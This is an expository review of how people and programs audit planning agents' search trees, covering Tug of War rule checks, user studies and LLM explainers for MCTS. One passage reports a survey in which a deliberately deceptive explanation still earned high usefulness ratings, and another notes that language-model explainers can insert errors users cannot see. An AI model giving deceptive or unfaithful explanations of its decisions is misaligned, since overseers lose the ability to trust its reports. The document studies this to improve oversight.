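KataGo's tree never contains an impossible position, because it uses the rules of Go to work out the result of each move. Many planners have no exact rules to search with and must learn to predict what an action leads to, so their trees can contain situations that could never happen. An auditor who knows the rules of the game can spot these errors without the expertise needed to judge who is winning a Go position.

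Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) at Oregon State University built an agent with a learned transition model and searched its trees for false predictions. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations.

### The game and the agent

The agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game that the team made with the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II. The map has a top lane and a bottom lane, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player can buy buildings in one lane. Each building then produces one unit per round, and the units march towards the enemy base and fight whatever they meet. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds,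 the player with the most damaged base loses. According to *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022), the US defense research agency DARPA paid for the work through a $7.1 million grant for explainable AI.

The agent receives each situation as a list of quantities with plain meanings, including the round number, the health of the four bases, the agent's unspent money, both players' buildings, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. The list leaves out the health of individual units and their exact positions.

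Three learned components work on these lists:

- The action ranker scores every purchase the agent could make and keeps only the best few. It plays the part that the prior plays in AlphaGo, but the cut is absolute.
- The transition model takes the present situation and both players' purchases and predicts the situation 30 seconds later.
- The evaluator gives a probability to each of eight endings, since any of the four bases can be the one that falls or the one with the lowest health after round 40. The four endings that favor the agent add up to its chance of winning.

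Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) explain in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* that a single network serves as both ranker and evaluator. The network learned by playing against a pool of earlier agents, and the team trained the transition model separately on recorded games.

The search looks two rounds ahead, or one minute of play. It keeps 20 purchases for the agent and 10 for the enemy in the first round, then 5 and 3 in the second. A full tree therefore has 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 leaves. The transition model makes 200 predictions for the first round and 3,000 for the second. Minimax then carries the leaf values back to the root, and the agent makes the purchase with the highest worst-case value.

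This is tiny compared with the millions of positions AlphaZero searched for each move, but still far more than a person can read. Each predicted situation includes 48 unit counts, and a game of 40 rounds can produce 128,000 predictions.

### Four hours with 13 lost games

The first study had five participants, three who had developed the system's software and two who had designed the agent and its training. They worked together for about four hours in several sessions, using a viewer that showed a replay of the game next to the tree. The viewer first showed only the principal variation, and the team could then open other branches one at a time.

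The team collected 13 games that the agent had lost, reasoning that errors had probably contributed to the losses. Early rounds were a poor place to look because a strong agent can recover from a bad early purchase, so nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The team then concentrated on rounds just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and on rounds where the estimates differed sharply between purchases.

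The drops served the same purpose as the fall in AlphaGo's estimate at move 87, but here the team could open the tree behind each estimate. Several of the predictions they found there were impossible:

- *Rising health.* Nothing in Tug of War repairs a base. In one branch, however, the transition model predicted that a nearly destroyed base would have more health a round later.
- *Units from nowhere.* The model predicted two enemy immortals although the enemy had no building that could produce them.
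- *Leaks between lanes.* In two branches both players bought only in the top lane, so the bottom lane should have developed identically. The predicted number of marines there differed.
- *Play after defeat.* The model predicted that one of the agent's bases would fall to about zero health, which ends the game. The search continued for another round, and the evaluator gave the impossible situation that followed some chance of winning. Minimax carried this value to the root and ranked the lost line above an arguably better one.

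The team also found an error that broke no rule. Two nearly identical series of purchases led to nearly identical situations, but the evaluator predicted a win in the top lane for one and in the bottom lane for the other.

Most of these errors have short general descriptions, so a program can look for more of them. The team wrote a script that searched every tree from six lost games for predictions that a base's health would rise. In four of the six games, it found this error in the trees just before the defeat. Some of the predicted rises exceeded 10%, an error large enough that it could decide a close game.

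### From single findings to database queries

Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) turned the script into a general method in *Beyond Value*. They borrowed the idea from CheckList, a method for testing language software with thousands of sentences generated from human-written templates. They stored every one of the game agent's search trees in a database with tables for games, situations, actions and estimated chances of winning. A person writes one of three kinds of rule, and the system converts it into a query that returns every prediction that conflicts with the rule.

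A *static rule* concerns one predicted situation. For example, no situation may contain an immortal if its owner has no building that produces immortals.

A *transition rule* compares a situation with the one predicted to follow it. To find rises in the health of the agent's top base, a user types

inputState.friendlyHealthTop < outputState.friendlyHealthTop

and the interface shows a bar chart of the violations in each round. Clicking on a bar opens the tree with the faulty predictions highlighted.

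A *symmetry rule* compares the predictions for a situation and an altered copy of it. The two lanes are equivalent, so if the evaluator gives a 70% chance of destroying the enemy's top base, it should give about 70% for the bottom base once the lanes are swapped. The swapped situation never occurred in the search, so the system has to create it and run the networks on it.

The developers tried the method on one 29-decision game that the agent lost. The agent won 80 to 90% of its games against opponents that did not search.

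| Rule that the predictions broke | Violations | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base cannot gain health | 26,540 | Almost every decision after the first two |
| The agent's top base cannot gain health | 2,403 | 5 decisions |
| A base cannot lose health if the opponent has no buildings | 6,311 | The first 5 decisions |
| Immortals need a building that produces them | 663 | 3 decisions, mostly the last |
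| Banelings need a building that produces them | 2 | The second decision |

Lam and colleagues report that the 26,540 violations were about a quarter of the game's 103,520 predicted transitions. The share is less certain than the count, because they also report that no tree had more than 1,227 transitions, so 29 trees could contain at most about 35,600.

Counts like these can suggest what causes the errors. The agent seldom bought immortals and often bought banelings, which are cheaper. The developers suspect that the transition model had seen too few immortals in training to learn where they come from. They also noticed that false rises in health were most common when the agent's base was already weak. A possible reason, given in their 2021 study, is that an agent that usually wins rarely has a badly damaged base, so its training data contain few examples. KataGo's network probably misjudged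 rings of stones for a similar reason.

### Seven students write 126 rules

The developers already knew the agent's weaknesses, so Lam and colleagues tested whether others could write useful rules. They recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning but had never seen the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, each student spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules.

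The students wrote 126 rules, which the research team sorted by hand. The team judged 98 sound, meaning that any violation proves an error. Another 12 were plausible, so a violation would justify a closer look. One plausible rule was that banelings should damage the enemy's base if the enemy has bought no buildings that produce immortals, which beat banelings. This is usually true. The other 16 rules were wrong.

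About two-thirds of the sound and plausible rules were new rather than variations on examples the students had been given. Some exposed errors that surprised the team. One student checked for predictions that the agent could still win through the top lane after its top base had fallen, and found that the evaluator sometimes made them.

One rule in eight was wrong, and the interface shows a violation of a wrong rule the same way it shows a real error. The people who had made the game could identify the wrong rules. In a field such as medicine or logistics, where nobody wrote the rules, identifying the wrong ones would take longer and leave more doubt.

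### Which rules need a tree

Static and transition rules apply to predicted situations, so an auditor can't use them on a pure policy, which records no predictions. Symmetry rules do work on a pure policy because they need only inputs and outputs. The auditor can swap the lanes and check whether the chosen purchase moves to the other lane.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies this kind of rule to Leela Chess Zero without inspecting its search tree. In chess positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the program's evaluations of these equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In another test, the program recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move was played, the estimate fell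 to zero because the move was a blunder.

These evaluations came from searches of 400 nodes. Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Search therefore corrects some of the evaluator's inconsistencies, but large ones remain, even in a program that plays better than any human.

### The assumption of a sound planner

Both Oregon State studies rest on the same argument. Minimax is a known procedure that combines predictions correctly, so if the ranker, the transition model and the evaluator were perfect, the agent would play perfectly. Any mistake must therefore start in one of the three, and people can check predictions one at a time instead of working out how 3,000 leaf values produced a decision. If the argument holds, a person can audit an agent that plays better than they do, because they don't need strategic skill to notice a false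 prediction such as a base healing itself.

One of the team's own findings may be an exception. Lam and colleagues note that play after defeat may come from a fault in how the program builds its tree, which is not a trained part of the system. The transition model had predicted a base with almost no health left, and the program should have treated the base as destroyed and stopped there.

Minimax also treats the enemy as if it could see the agent's purchase and reply to it, but both players buy before each round, apparently without seeing each other's purchase. If each player simply picks one of the three unit types, some enemy choice beats whatever the agent picks, so minimax rates all three options as losses. Yet a player who picks at random would do as well as the opponent. Perfect networks would not remove this pessimism, because it comes from the planner.

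Other planners need their own justification. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied invented games in which more search can lead to worse decisions. They proved that this can happen to a common form of MCTS even with a perfect evaluator, if every inferior move loses and the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of nodes searched. For 1,000 nodes, c would have to be about 8,500, which is far too large for practical use. In experiments, they also found the effect in a range of invented games with imperfect evaluators. A planner's soundness therefore can't be assumed, although the proof doesn't suggest that ordinary game programs are unsound.

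Even a sound planner can turn small prediction errors into a bad plan, because it picks the option that looks best, and an option can look best because the model mispredicts its outcome. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in planners that search over latent states. In a task where an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded in 56% of trials after 11 rounds of search but 39% after 30, even though the predicted result kept improving. Scores based on the model's predictions were little better than chance at telling failing plans from working ones.

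The Tug of War agent compares only 20 purchases, so it has fewer chances to pick one that looks good only because of a prediction error. But an auditor who checks a random sample of its predictions may still underestimate the errors behind the purchases it makes. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, where engineers often develop the component that predicts traffic separately from the one that steers, and the combined system can fail even when each component passes its own tests.

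### Purchases that never enter the tree

A player can have tens of thousands of possible purchases, and the ranker keeps 20. If it discards the best one, the agent plays badly even if every prediction in the tree is correct. The sound-planner argument covers this case, since the ranker is a learned component. The checking method can't detect the error, because a discarded purchase has no predicted situation that could break a rule.

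The published findings reflect this gap. Khanna and colleagues prepared a list of ten errors for a later experiment with people from outside the team, with five in the transition model, five in the evaluator and none in the ranker. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, a page about a later version of the viewer, likewise lists only the transition model and the evaluator as components where the tool helps find errors. The ranker may have been accurate, but a method that examines only surviving branches could not have established that.

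Using one network as both ranker and evaluator makes the gap worse. If the network underrates a kind of purchase, it removes that purchase before the search evaluates its consequences. AlphaGo's prior and value network may also have underrated the same moves, but its search, unlike this agent's, could eventually reach an unlikely move.

Pruning the enemy's purchases causes a different error. Minimax protects the agent only against replies in the tree, so a missing reply makes the agent's position look safer than it is. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues describe a lost game in which the agent predicted that the enemy would buy a single immortal. The enemy instead bought nine marines in the bottom lane, and the agent later lost its base there. The paper does not report whether that purchase was among the ten replies the search considered. If it was, the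 fault lay in the predictions that followed it or in their values; otherwise, the ranker had pruned a dangerous reply.

A developer could answer that question from the stored tree, and test the ranker more widely by adding a sample of discarded purchases back into the search. If the search then rated some of them best, the ranker would have discarded them in error. Neither study by Lam and colleagues reports such a test.

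### How many errors changed a decision

A false prediction does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. Suppose purchase A is worth 0.80 against the enemy's best reply and purchase B is worth 0.70, so the agent buys A. The enemy's second-best reply to B leaves the agent with 0.74. If a false prediction raises the 0.70 to 0.95, the worst case for B becomes 0.74 and the agent still buys A. If a false prediction lowers the value of one reply to A from 0.90 to 0.60, A falls below B and the agent buys B. Minimax takes the lowest value at the enemy's turn, so one prediction that is too low can change the decision, while one that is too high often cannot. The pattern reverses at the agent's own second purchase, where minimax takes the highest value.

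Errors that affect all branches equally also cancel out. If the transition model adds the same few points of health to the enemy's base after every purchase, the agent may still rank the purchases in the same order. An agent can therefore make thousands of false predictions in a game and still win most of its games. Wei and colleagues likewise report that, across research on learned models, more accurate predictions often do not bring better results.

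The evidence that the Tug of War errors changed decisions is thin. Lam and colleagues concede that the errors were "not necessarily visible" in the action the agent chose, though play after defeat did change the ranking of two lines in one tree. Tabatabai and colleagues give another suggestive case from late in their lost game. The agent gave its top-ranked purchase an estimated 98.7% chance of winning, and gave the next purchase, which was the same except for one fewer marine, a 0.5% chance. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, and the error may have decided which purchase ranked first.

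Many other errors were small. Khanna and colleagues selected ten errors that had occurred naturally and exaggerated nine to make them easier to notice.

The choice of games also limits the conclusions. Rising health appeared shortly before defeat in four of six lost games, but the team did not report running the script on games the agent won. If the error is just as common in those games, it does little to explain why the agent loses. The 2022 database has a field that records whether the agent won each game, so the comparison would take little more than one extra condition in a query.

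To test directly whether a false prediction affects the agent's choice, a developer could correct it, for example by holding a base's health at its previous level, then rerun the evaluator and minimax to see whether the purchase changes. This would be easy to run because the tree has only 3,000 leaves and the rule for combining them is known. The results would separate the errors that change the purchase from the thousands that do not, so developers would know which to repair first.

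### Rules need readable situations

Lam and colleagues limit their method to agents that search over states people can interpret. They exclude systems such as MuZero, whose latent states have no quantity labeled "base health" that a rule could use. Even when the states are interpretable, rules can check only the quantities those states include. For example, no rule can check the health of a single marine, because the agent's description of the game leaves it out.

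An agent can also make readable predictions without a tree. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) describes a Tug of War agent that does not search. For each purchase, its network predicts 17 quantities with plain meanings, such as the damage that immortals will do to the top base, and computes the purchase's value from them. In one lost game, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend, but bought only one building. The predictions showed that a larger purchase would have held the lane, but that overly optimistic predictions for the top lane had outweighed this advantage. An auditor could find this error without a tree, though the predictions gave no sequence of situations to check step by step.

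## Do people find more errors with the tree than without it?

The people who searched the Tug of War agent's trees had either built the agent or studied reinforcement learning, and they could use scripts and database queries. Many auditors will have none of these advantages. The Oregon State group ran what appears to be the most direct test of whether the tree helps such people, reported in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (2021) by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues. Two groups of participants saw the same agent play the same game, but one could see its search tree and the other could see only a value for each purchase.

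### One agent behind two displays

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned their 22 participants to two groups of 11. The participants were students who had played strategy games but had no expertise in AI.

The tree group's display first showed the current situation and the agent's five best purchases, each paired with the enemy reply that the agent rated most effective. The predicted situation one round later appeared below each pair, followed by a second round of purchases and predictions. Participants could add more purchases or open deeper branches. For the values group, the researchers removed everything below the first row of purchases. Both displays used the same agent, so any difference between the groups did not come from the agent's play.

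The values group apparently saw values from the two-round search, whereas a pure policy would have only unsearched estimates. The comparison therefore tests whether seeing the tree helps, but does not measure any benefit from using search to compute the values.

Each participant reviewed seven decisions from a game that the agent won in round 37. For each decision, they predicted what the agent would buy, watched the replay, studied the display for two minutes and answered written questions.

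### What the two groups wrote

The researchers counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the display.

| Type of statement | Values only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of what the display shows | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about how the agent reasons | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |
| Participants who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

More than half of the difference in the totals comes from observations, which is unsurprising because the tree gave people more to describe. The bug reports are more relevant to auditing, but there were only 13, and the category also included statements that the display was confusing. Three people wrote the values group's four bug reports. Four people wrote the eight of the tree group's nine that Dodge and colleagues appear to quote, and two of those people wrote three each. The tree may therefore have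 helped a few people report more problems without greatly increasing the number of people who found any.

The researchers warn that their study is too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. Even the gap between 10 and 5 participants in the last row is uncertain, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 16 if the display made no difference. The researchers also did not check the reports against a list of known errors, so the counts can't be used to tell which group was right more often.

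### Failed predictions and disputed purchases

The groups differed more clearly in what they reported. All four reports from the values group questioned the agent's strategy. Three asked why it had left money unspent in round 36, and the fourth asked why it had not concentrated on the enemy's weaker base. The agent won the game one round later, so leaving the money unspent did not make it lose. The values alone gave these participants little to test their complaints with.

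In most of the quoted reports from the tree group, participants compared a prediction with what happened next. One noticed that only two immortals had appeared and that the prediction about marines was wrong. Another wrote that the agent had strengthened the bottom lane against an expected attack, but the attack came in the top lane. The same person later noticed the agent making this assumption again. A developer can look up such a prediction in the tree and trace it to a component.

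However, a failed prediction is not always an error. Under minimax, the agent predicted the attack it rated most dangerous, which was not necessarily the most likely, so an enemy attack elsewhere does not prove the rating wrong. The transition model has clearly failed only if it predicts the wrong result for the purchases both players actually made.

A pure policy does not make predictions of this kind, so finding more false ones is not the same as finding more bad decisions. The study did not measure whether the tree helped people find bad decisions.

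A tree can also mislead its readers. In an earlier study described in the same paper, all 11 students saw printed trees. Several became sure they knew the agent's long-term plan, and one felt "certain" it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the tree could not have shown a long-term plan. Other participants wanted to know where the win percentages came from, which the tree could not show.

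### Less effort but more frustration

Fifteen of the 22 participants in the main study completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The table shows the median scores that differed most. Higher scores mean a heavier load.

| Measure | Values only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 14.5 | 11 |
| Effort | 15.5 | 13 |
| Frustration | 3 | 9 |

The tree group found the task less demanding but more frustrating, although with so few respondents, one or two different answers could have changed a median rating considerably. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the frustration came from excessive work, especially work that did not help with the task. Participants who saw the tree complained that its boxes were too far apart and that they could not match the shapes to the units. A better drawing might fix these problems.

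Many participants also made little use of the tree's interactive features. Ten people, five in each group, only moved around the display and zoomed. They never opened a hidden branch, so they saw only the branches the designers had initially selected.

*Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that displays the work of AI research agents as a tree of pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths. To keep the overview readable, the tool groups neighbouring ruled-out paths into a single tile, so a reader who looks only at the overview would learn little about the options the agent rejected.

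### A procedure for reviewing decisions

Lam and colleagues warn that reading a tree without guidance can resemble "searching for a needle in a haystack". To provide guidance, the Oregon State group adapted after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator leads the session, and an assessor judges the agent. After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) has seven steps:

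1. The facilitator explains the game and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor states what should happen in the next round or rounds.
4. The assessor watches the replay and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor explains why it happened, and then examines the agent's tree or values.
6. The assessor says what they would change about the decision.
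7. After the last decision, the assessor draws conclusions about the agent as a whole.

Assessors repeat steps 3 to 6 for every decision under review. Making a prediction first encourages them to form their own view before they see what the agent did. Both groups in the comparison of trees and values followed this procedure, so it does not explain the difference between them, and the study could not show whether the procedure itself helps.

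### Ten known errors and 65 readers

Khanna and colleagues tested the procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken an AI class. They used coin flips to assign 33 people to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone saw the same trees, which showed 5 of the 20 purchases the agent had searched: the top two, the median and the bottom two. The trees came from two decisions in a game the agent lost, and each decision contained five known errors.

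Both groups predicted what the agent would buy and described what it did. Only the procedure group had to explain the purchase and suggest changes. This group then had to finish each row of the tree before starting another. For every problem they marked, they described what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change. The other group could move around the tree freely and only described each problem.

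Participants earned one point for marking an error in the right place and up to one more for describing it correctly, so the ten errors were worth 20 points. Recall is the share of those 20 points that a participant earned. Precision is the participant's points divided by the most their reports could have earned, at two points each.

| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
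| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all errors | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, transition model errors | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, evaluator errors | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision, all errors | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The procedure nearly tripled recall, from about 1.6 points to 4.7, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for better precision is weaker. The improvement was barely statistically significant overall, and it was not significant when the researchers analyzed the two types of error separately.

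The better group still missed more than three-quarters of the available points, even though the researchers had chosen trees that contained errors and had exaggerated nine of the ten errors. In one case, they raised the predicted number of marines to 21 in a lane whose buildings could produce only four. Nobody in the group without the procedure found the one error that the researchers had not exaggerated, which was a single missing marine in a lane where the purchases had not changed.

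Precision was also low, so a developer would have to sort through many reports that identified no known error or repeated one already reported. The instructions may have contributed, because the researchers did not define an error and told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." The two-hour sessions also seem to have been too short for participants to finish the task.

The procedure group spent more time on both decisions, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time rather than the questions. Its members did not report a significantly higher workload, although 14 of the 65 participants skipped that questionnaire.

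Everyone saw the tree, so these results show the benefit of the procedure, not the tree. But they suggest that giving people a tree is far from enough. People may contribute more by writing rules for a program to check, as the seven graduate students did, than by inspecting predictions one at a time.

Participants' labels for problems offer some support for this idea. People who used general concepts, such as "health prediction", tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.5. Thinking in general terms may have helped them recognize the same error elsewhere, but people who were already better at the task may also have written better labels.

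### Explanations that people find useful

Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, asked which information from a search people find useful. Their survey used SameGame, a puzzle in which the player removes groups of blocks of the same color. A program chose moves by MCTS, and the researchers filled in templates to explain why it recommended one move over another. Most of the 22 respondents were AI experts but new to the game.

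Respondents gave an average usefulness rating of 2.47 out of 5 to explanations that contained only search statistics, such as the best score found and the number of times the program had evaluated a move. Explanations based on the board, such as the size of the groups a move would create, averaged 3.79, and combinations of the two averaged 3.50. Respondents rated statistics about a single move without its alternatives lowest, at 2.05. Visit counts and average values, the easiest things to log, may mean little to a reader unless the explanation connects them to the situation.

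The survey also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. Respondents still rated it 3.45 for usefulness, well above the average for honest search statistics. Sironi and colleagues suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense. If so, an auditor's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that they checked it. The survey measured opinions and did not ask anyone to find an error. Each type of explanation also came with a different board, which may have affected the ratings.

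### Judging agents without a tree

People can learn something about an agent's quality without any tree. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* (2022), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues asked ten people to rank six agents that played a four-in-a-row game on a 9-by-4 board. They trained one network and made five worse versions by adding random noise to its weights. None of the agents searched, but the displays showed the network's score for every move.

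Two participants ranked all six agents correctly, which a random guess would do once in 720 attempts. The four participants who watched many games and spent less time on each placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly, compared with 2 for the five who studied fewer games more closely. Watching more games protected them from being misled when a weak agent happened to beat a strong one.

This suggests that an auditor who wants to know which agent is better may learn more from additional games than from studying a few decisions closely. The evidence is indirect, because participants chose their own approach and everyone had access to the move scores. Ranking agents also does not show where any of them goes wrong, and the tree might help people find those errors.

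### The comparison that is still missing

No known later or larger study compares a search tree with bare action values. The group's larger study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), came earlier and used an agent without a tree. It tested two kinds of explanation with 124 people. One highlighted the parts of the game that most influenced the agent, and the other used bars to show the types of reward it expected. Only people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw no explanation.

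The nearest later experiment is in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025). Seventy people saw a video and four snapshots of a virtual robot that failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. These participants understood the failures significantly better than the 33 who did not get these pictures. The result shows that readable pictures of alternative situations can help people without AI training, but the experiment did not compare a tree with values.

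A stronger test would combine the two Oregon State designs by giving people decisions with known faults and showing the tree to only half of the people. The faults would have to include bad purchases as well as false predictions. People who see only values cannot find a false prediction deeper in the tree, so a test that used only those errors would be biased toward the tree.

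## Language models that explain a search tree to its users

People who read the Tug of War trees missed most of the known errors, even with a procedure to guide them. Other researchers have built programs that read a tree for its users and answer questions about it in plain language. These programs need a record of the search, which a pure policy doesn't produce. A language model that writes the answers can also add its own errors, and a user who reads only the answer will not see them.

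### Why a raw tree is hard to read

The Tug of War agent searched to a fixed depth and kept a fixed number of purchases at each step, but an MCTS tree is lopsided, with hundreds of nodes below one action and perhaps two below the next. The value stored for each action is an average over sampled futures, which does not show how those futures differ. The search soon stops visiting the actions it rejects, so it collects little evidence about them. Baier and Kaisers point out that the search can also go a long time without trying an action because another action had better early samples by chance.

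An average score can also hide a proven result. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Breakthrough, a game in which each side races to get a piece across the board. On a scale from −1 to 1, the chosen move averaged 0.46 and an alternative averaged 0.39, yet the search had proved that the chosen move wins. The program could report the proof because its version of MCTS also records the best and worst results still possible below each branch.

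Another of their examples shows how the program can make confident claims from little evidence. In a balanced position in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, it described 89 of the 221 legal moves as highly likely wins and 84 as highly likely losses. It gave a 100% chance of winning to one move that it didn't choose. The search had probably sampled many of these moves only once or twice, so a single simulated win was enough to produce a 100% estimate.

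Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, shorten trees by removing whole subtrees while trying to lose as little information as possible. They use entropy to measure how widely the search spread its visits. An equal split between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split has 0.08 bits. They suggest that when the entropy below an action is low, a program could state that the planner is confident about what to do next. That statement could mislead, because a high prior can concentrate the visits on one move whatever the search finds, as in the KataGo log described earlier.

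### Turning a question into a formula

*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer for a public transport service that picks up passengers on request. For each new request, MCTS simulates possible future requests and assigns the passenger to a vehicle. A dispatcher can then fill in a question template, which the explainer translates into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures.

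For example, a dispatcher might ask whether a passenger will arrive late. The explainer checks the formula

AG (t_est ≤ t_d + t_allowed)

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d is the requested time and t_allowed is the permitted delay. A means "on every branch" and G means "at every step", so the formula requires the passenger to be on time in every future in the tree.

The explainer checks the formula at each node and records the delay wherever the formula fails. One late arrival makes the whole formula false, so the explainer also summarizes the failures. In the paper's example, the planner simulated about 150 futures, and the passenger was late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, mainly because the vehicle would make about four other stops first. MCTS samples promising branches more often, so this 10% is not necessarily the probability of a late arrival.

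The answer also depends on translating the question into the right formula. In their introduction, An and colleagues translate the same question as AG (t_est > t_allowed), which is true only if the passenger is late in every future. If the passenger is late in 10% of them, this formula is false, and a program that reported only that result would wrongly reassure the dispatcher. But the formula is short enough for a person to read and correct.

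In a survey, 82 people rated these explanations against a map and a drawing of the search tree. The explanations scored higher for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Participants did not have to find any errors, however, and the SameGame study showed that people can give high ratings even to deceptive explanations.

In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the question templates with a language model. Users type any question, and the model assigns it to one of 26 types and writes the logic for it. Ordinary code then computes the answer from the tree, and a language model puts the result into words.

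The researchers tested this system with 620 questions, each asked three times. They scored the answers with FactCC, an automatic measure of factual consistency. On the first attempt, GPT-4o alone scored 42%, while the framework with a GPT model scored 72%. Llama 3.1 scored 26% alone and 68% within the framework. Computing the evidence with code helped considerably, but more than a quarter of the answers still failed the check. FactCC is also a neural network, so some of these failures may be its mistakes.

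The full system, *LogiEx* (2026), also lets users ask "what if" questions that start new searches. Practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives. The drawback of this approach is that experts must first define the question types, variables and scoring functions for each application.

### A language model that reads the tree directly

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoid this preparation by leaving out the logic. Their system has five components:

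1. *Tree recording.* At each decision, the planner saves its tree, including the states, available actions, visit counts and value estimates.
2. *Intent extraction.* A language model, Llama 3.3, identifies the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns.
3. *Answerability detection.* Handwritten rules, with a person involved, determine whether the saved tree contains enough evidence for an answer.
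4. *Targeted expansion.* If the evidence is insufficient, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node instead of starting a new tree.
5. *Explanation generation.* The language model receives the question and the relevant statistics and writes the answer.

### When the tree holds too little evidence

The third component matters because a language model can write an equally fluent answer from two visits or 2,000. If every simulated future ends in a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth 0, the standard error of an average over n independent futures is at most 0.5/√n. This limit is about 0.35 for two futures and 0.025 for 400. These figures are only a rough guide because the samples in MCTS are not fully independent.

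The amount of evidence needed depends on the question. If a user asks why the agent did not go right, two visits to that branch may be enough to answer, because the search got two poor results and moved on. Two visits are far too few to tell the user what would have happened after going right, so the system would need to expand the branch further.

An answer from the added search shows what the planner would find now, which may differ from the reason it acted as it did. Suppose the planner gave Left 300 visits with an average of 0.50 and Right two visits with an average of 0.20, and chose Left. When a user asks about Right, the planner adds 300 visits there, and Right's average rises to 0.60. The new result makes Right look like the better action, but the planner originally passed over it because its only two samples were poor.

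The difference is harder to notice when the new search agrees with the old decision. If the average for Right settles at 0.30, an explanation might cite the 300 new visits as the reason the planner chose Left. The choice would then look well tested, although the planner had barely examined Right when it made the choice. To prevent this, the program should save the original tree before expanding it and label any evidence added afterward.

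Baier and Kaisers use separate commands for answers from the finished tree and answers that need more search. The first, "why not", compares two actions. The second, "think about", runs more search and shows the principal variations from before and after. The 2024 transport explainer also indicates when an answer comes from added search. In one example, it reports that the planner examined 74 new scenarios and that the alternative vehicle would deliver the passenger about 33 minutes early in 84% of them.

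Added search still helps an auditor. If a neglected action becomes the planner's first choice after more visits, the original search probably explored it too little. But the added search uses the same transition model and evaluator, so it can repeat their errors, as KataGo's longer searches did with rings of stones.

### Results on 21 questions

Lu and colleagues tested their system in FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent tries to cross slippery ice to a goal without falling into holes. They wrote 21 questions, paired each with a saved tree, and marked the correct interpretation by hand.

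| What the researchers checked | Correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 | 85.7% |
| State the question concerns | 20 of 21 | 95.2% |
| Action the question concerns | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |
| Path the question concerns | 19 of 21 | 90.5% |
| Whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Explanation mentions all the required evidence | 15 of 21 | 71.4% |

The perfect score for judging the evidence came from the handwritten rules and the person involved, so it does not show that a language model can judge it. The researchers plan to test one in that role.

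They did not evaluate the added search separately, since the earlier steps determine where it starts. But the language model misidentified the action in six of the 21 questions. If one of those questions needs more search, the planner could expand the wrong branch and give sound evidence about an action the user didn't ask about.

The last row of the table measures only whether an explanation mentions the agent's action, any action named in the question, and the risk, so an explanation that gives a wrong number can still pass. With only 21 questions, the result is also compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 86%.

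### A wrong number in a fluent explanation

Lu and colleagues print one explanation in full. It explains why the agent chose Left at square 6, using two paragraphs of prose, then a line of data for each of three actions, and finally a sentence that attributes the choice to Left's lower risk and higher average value.

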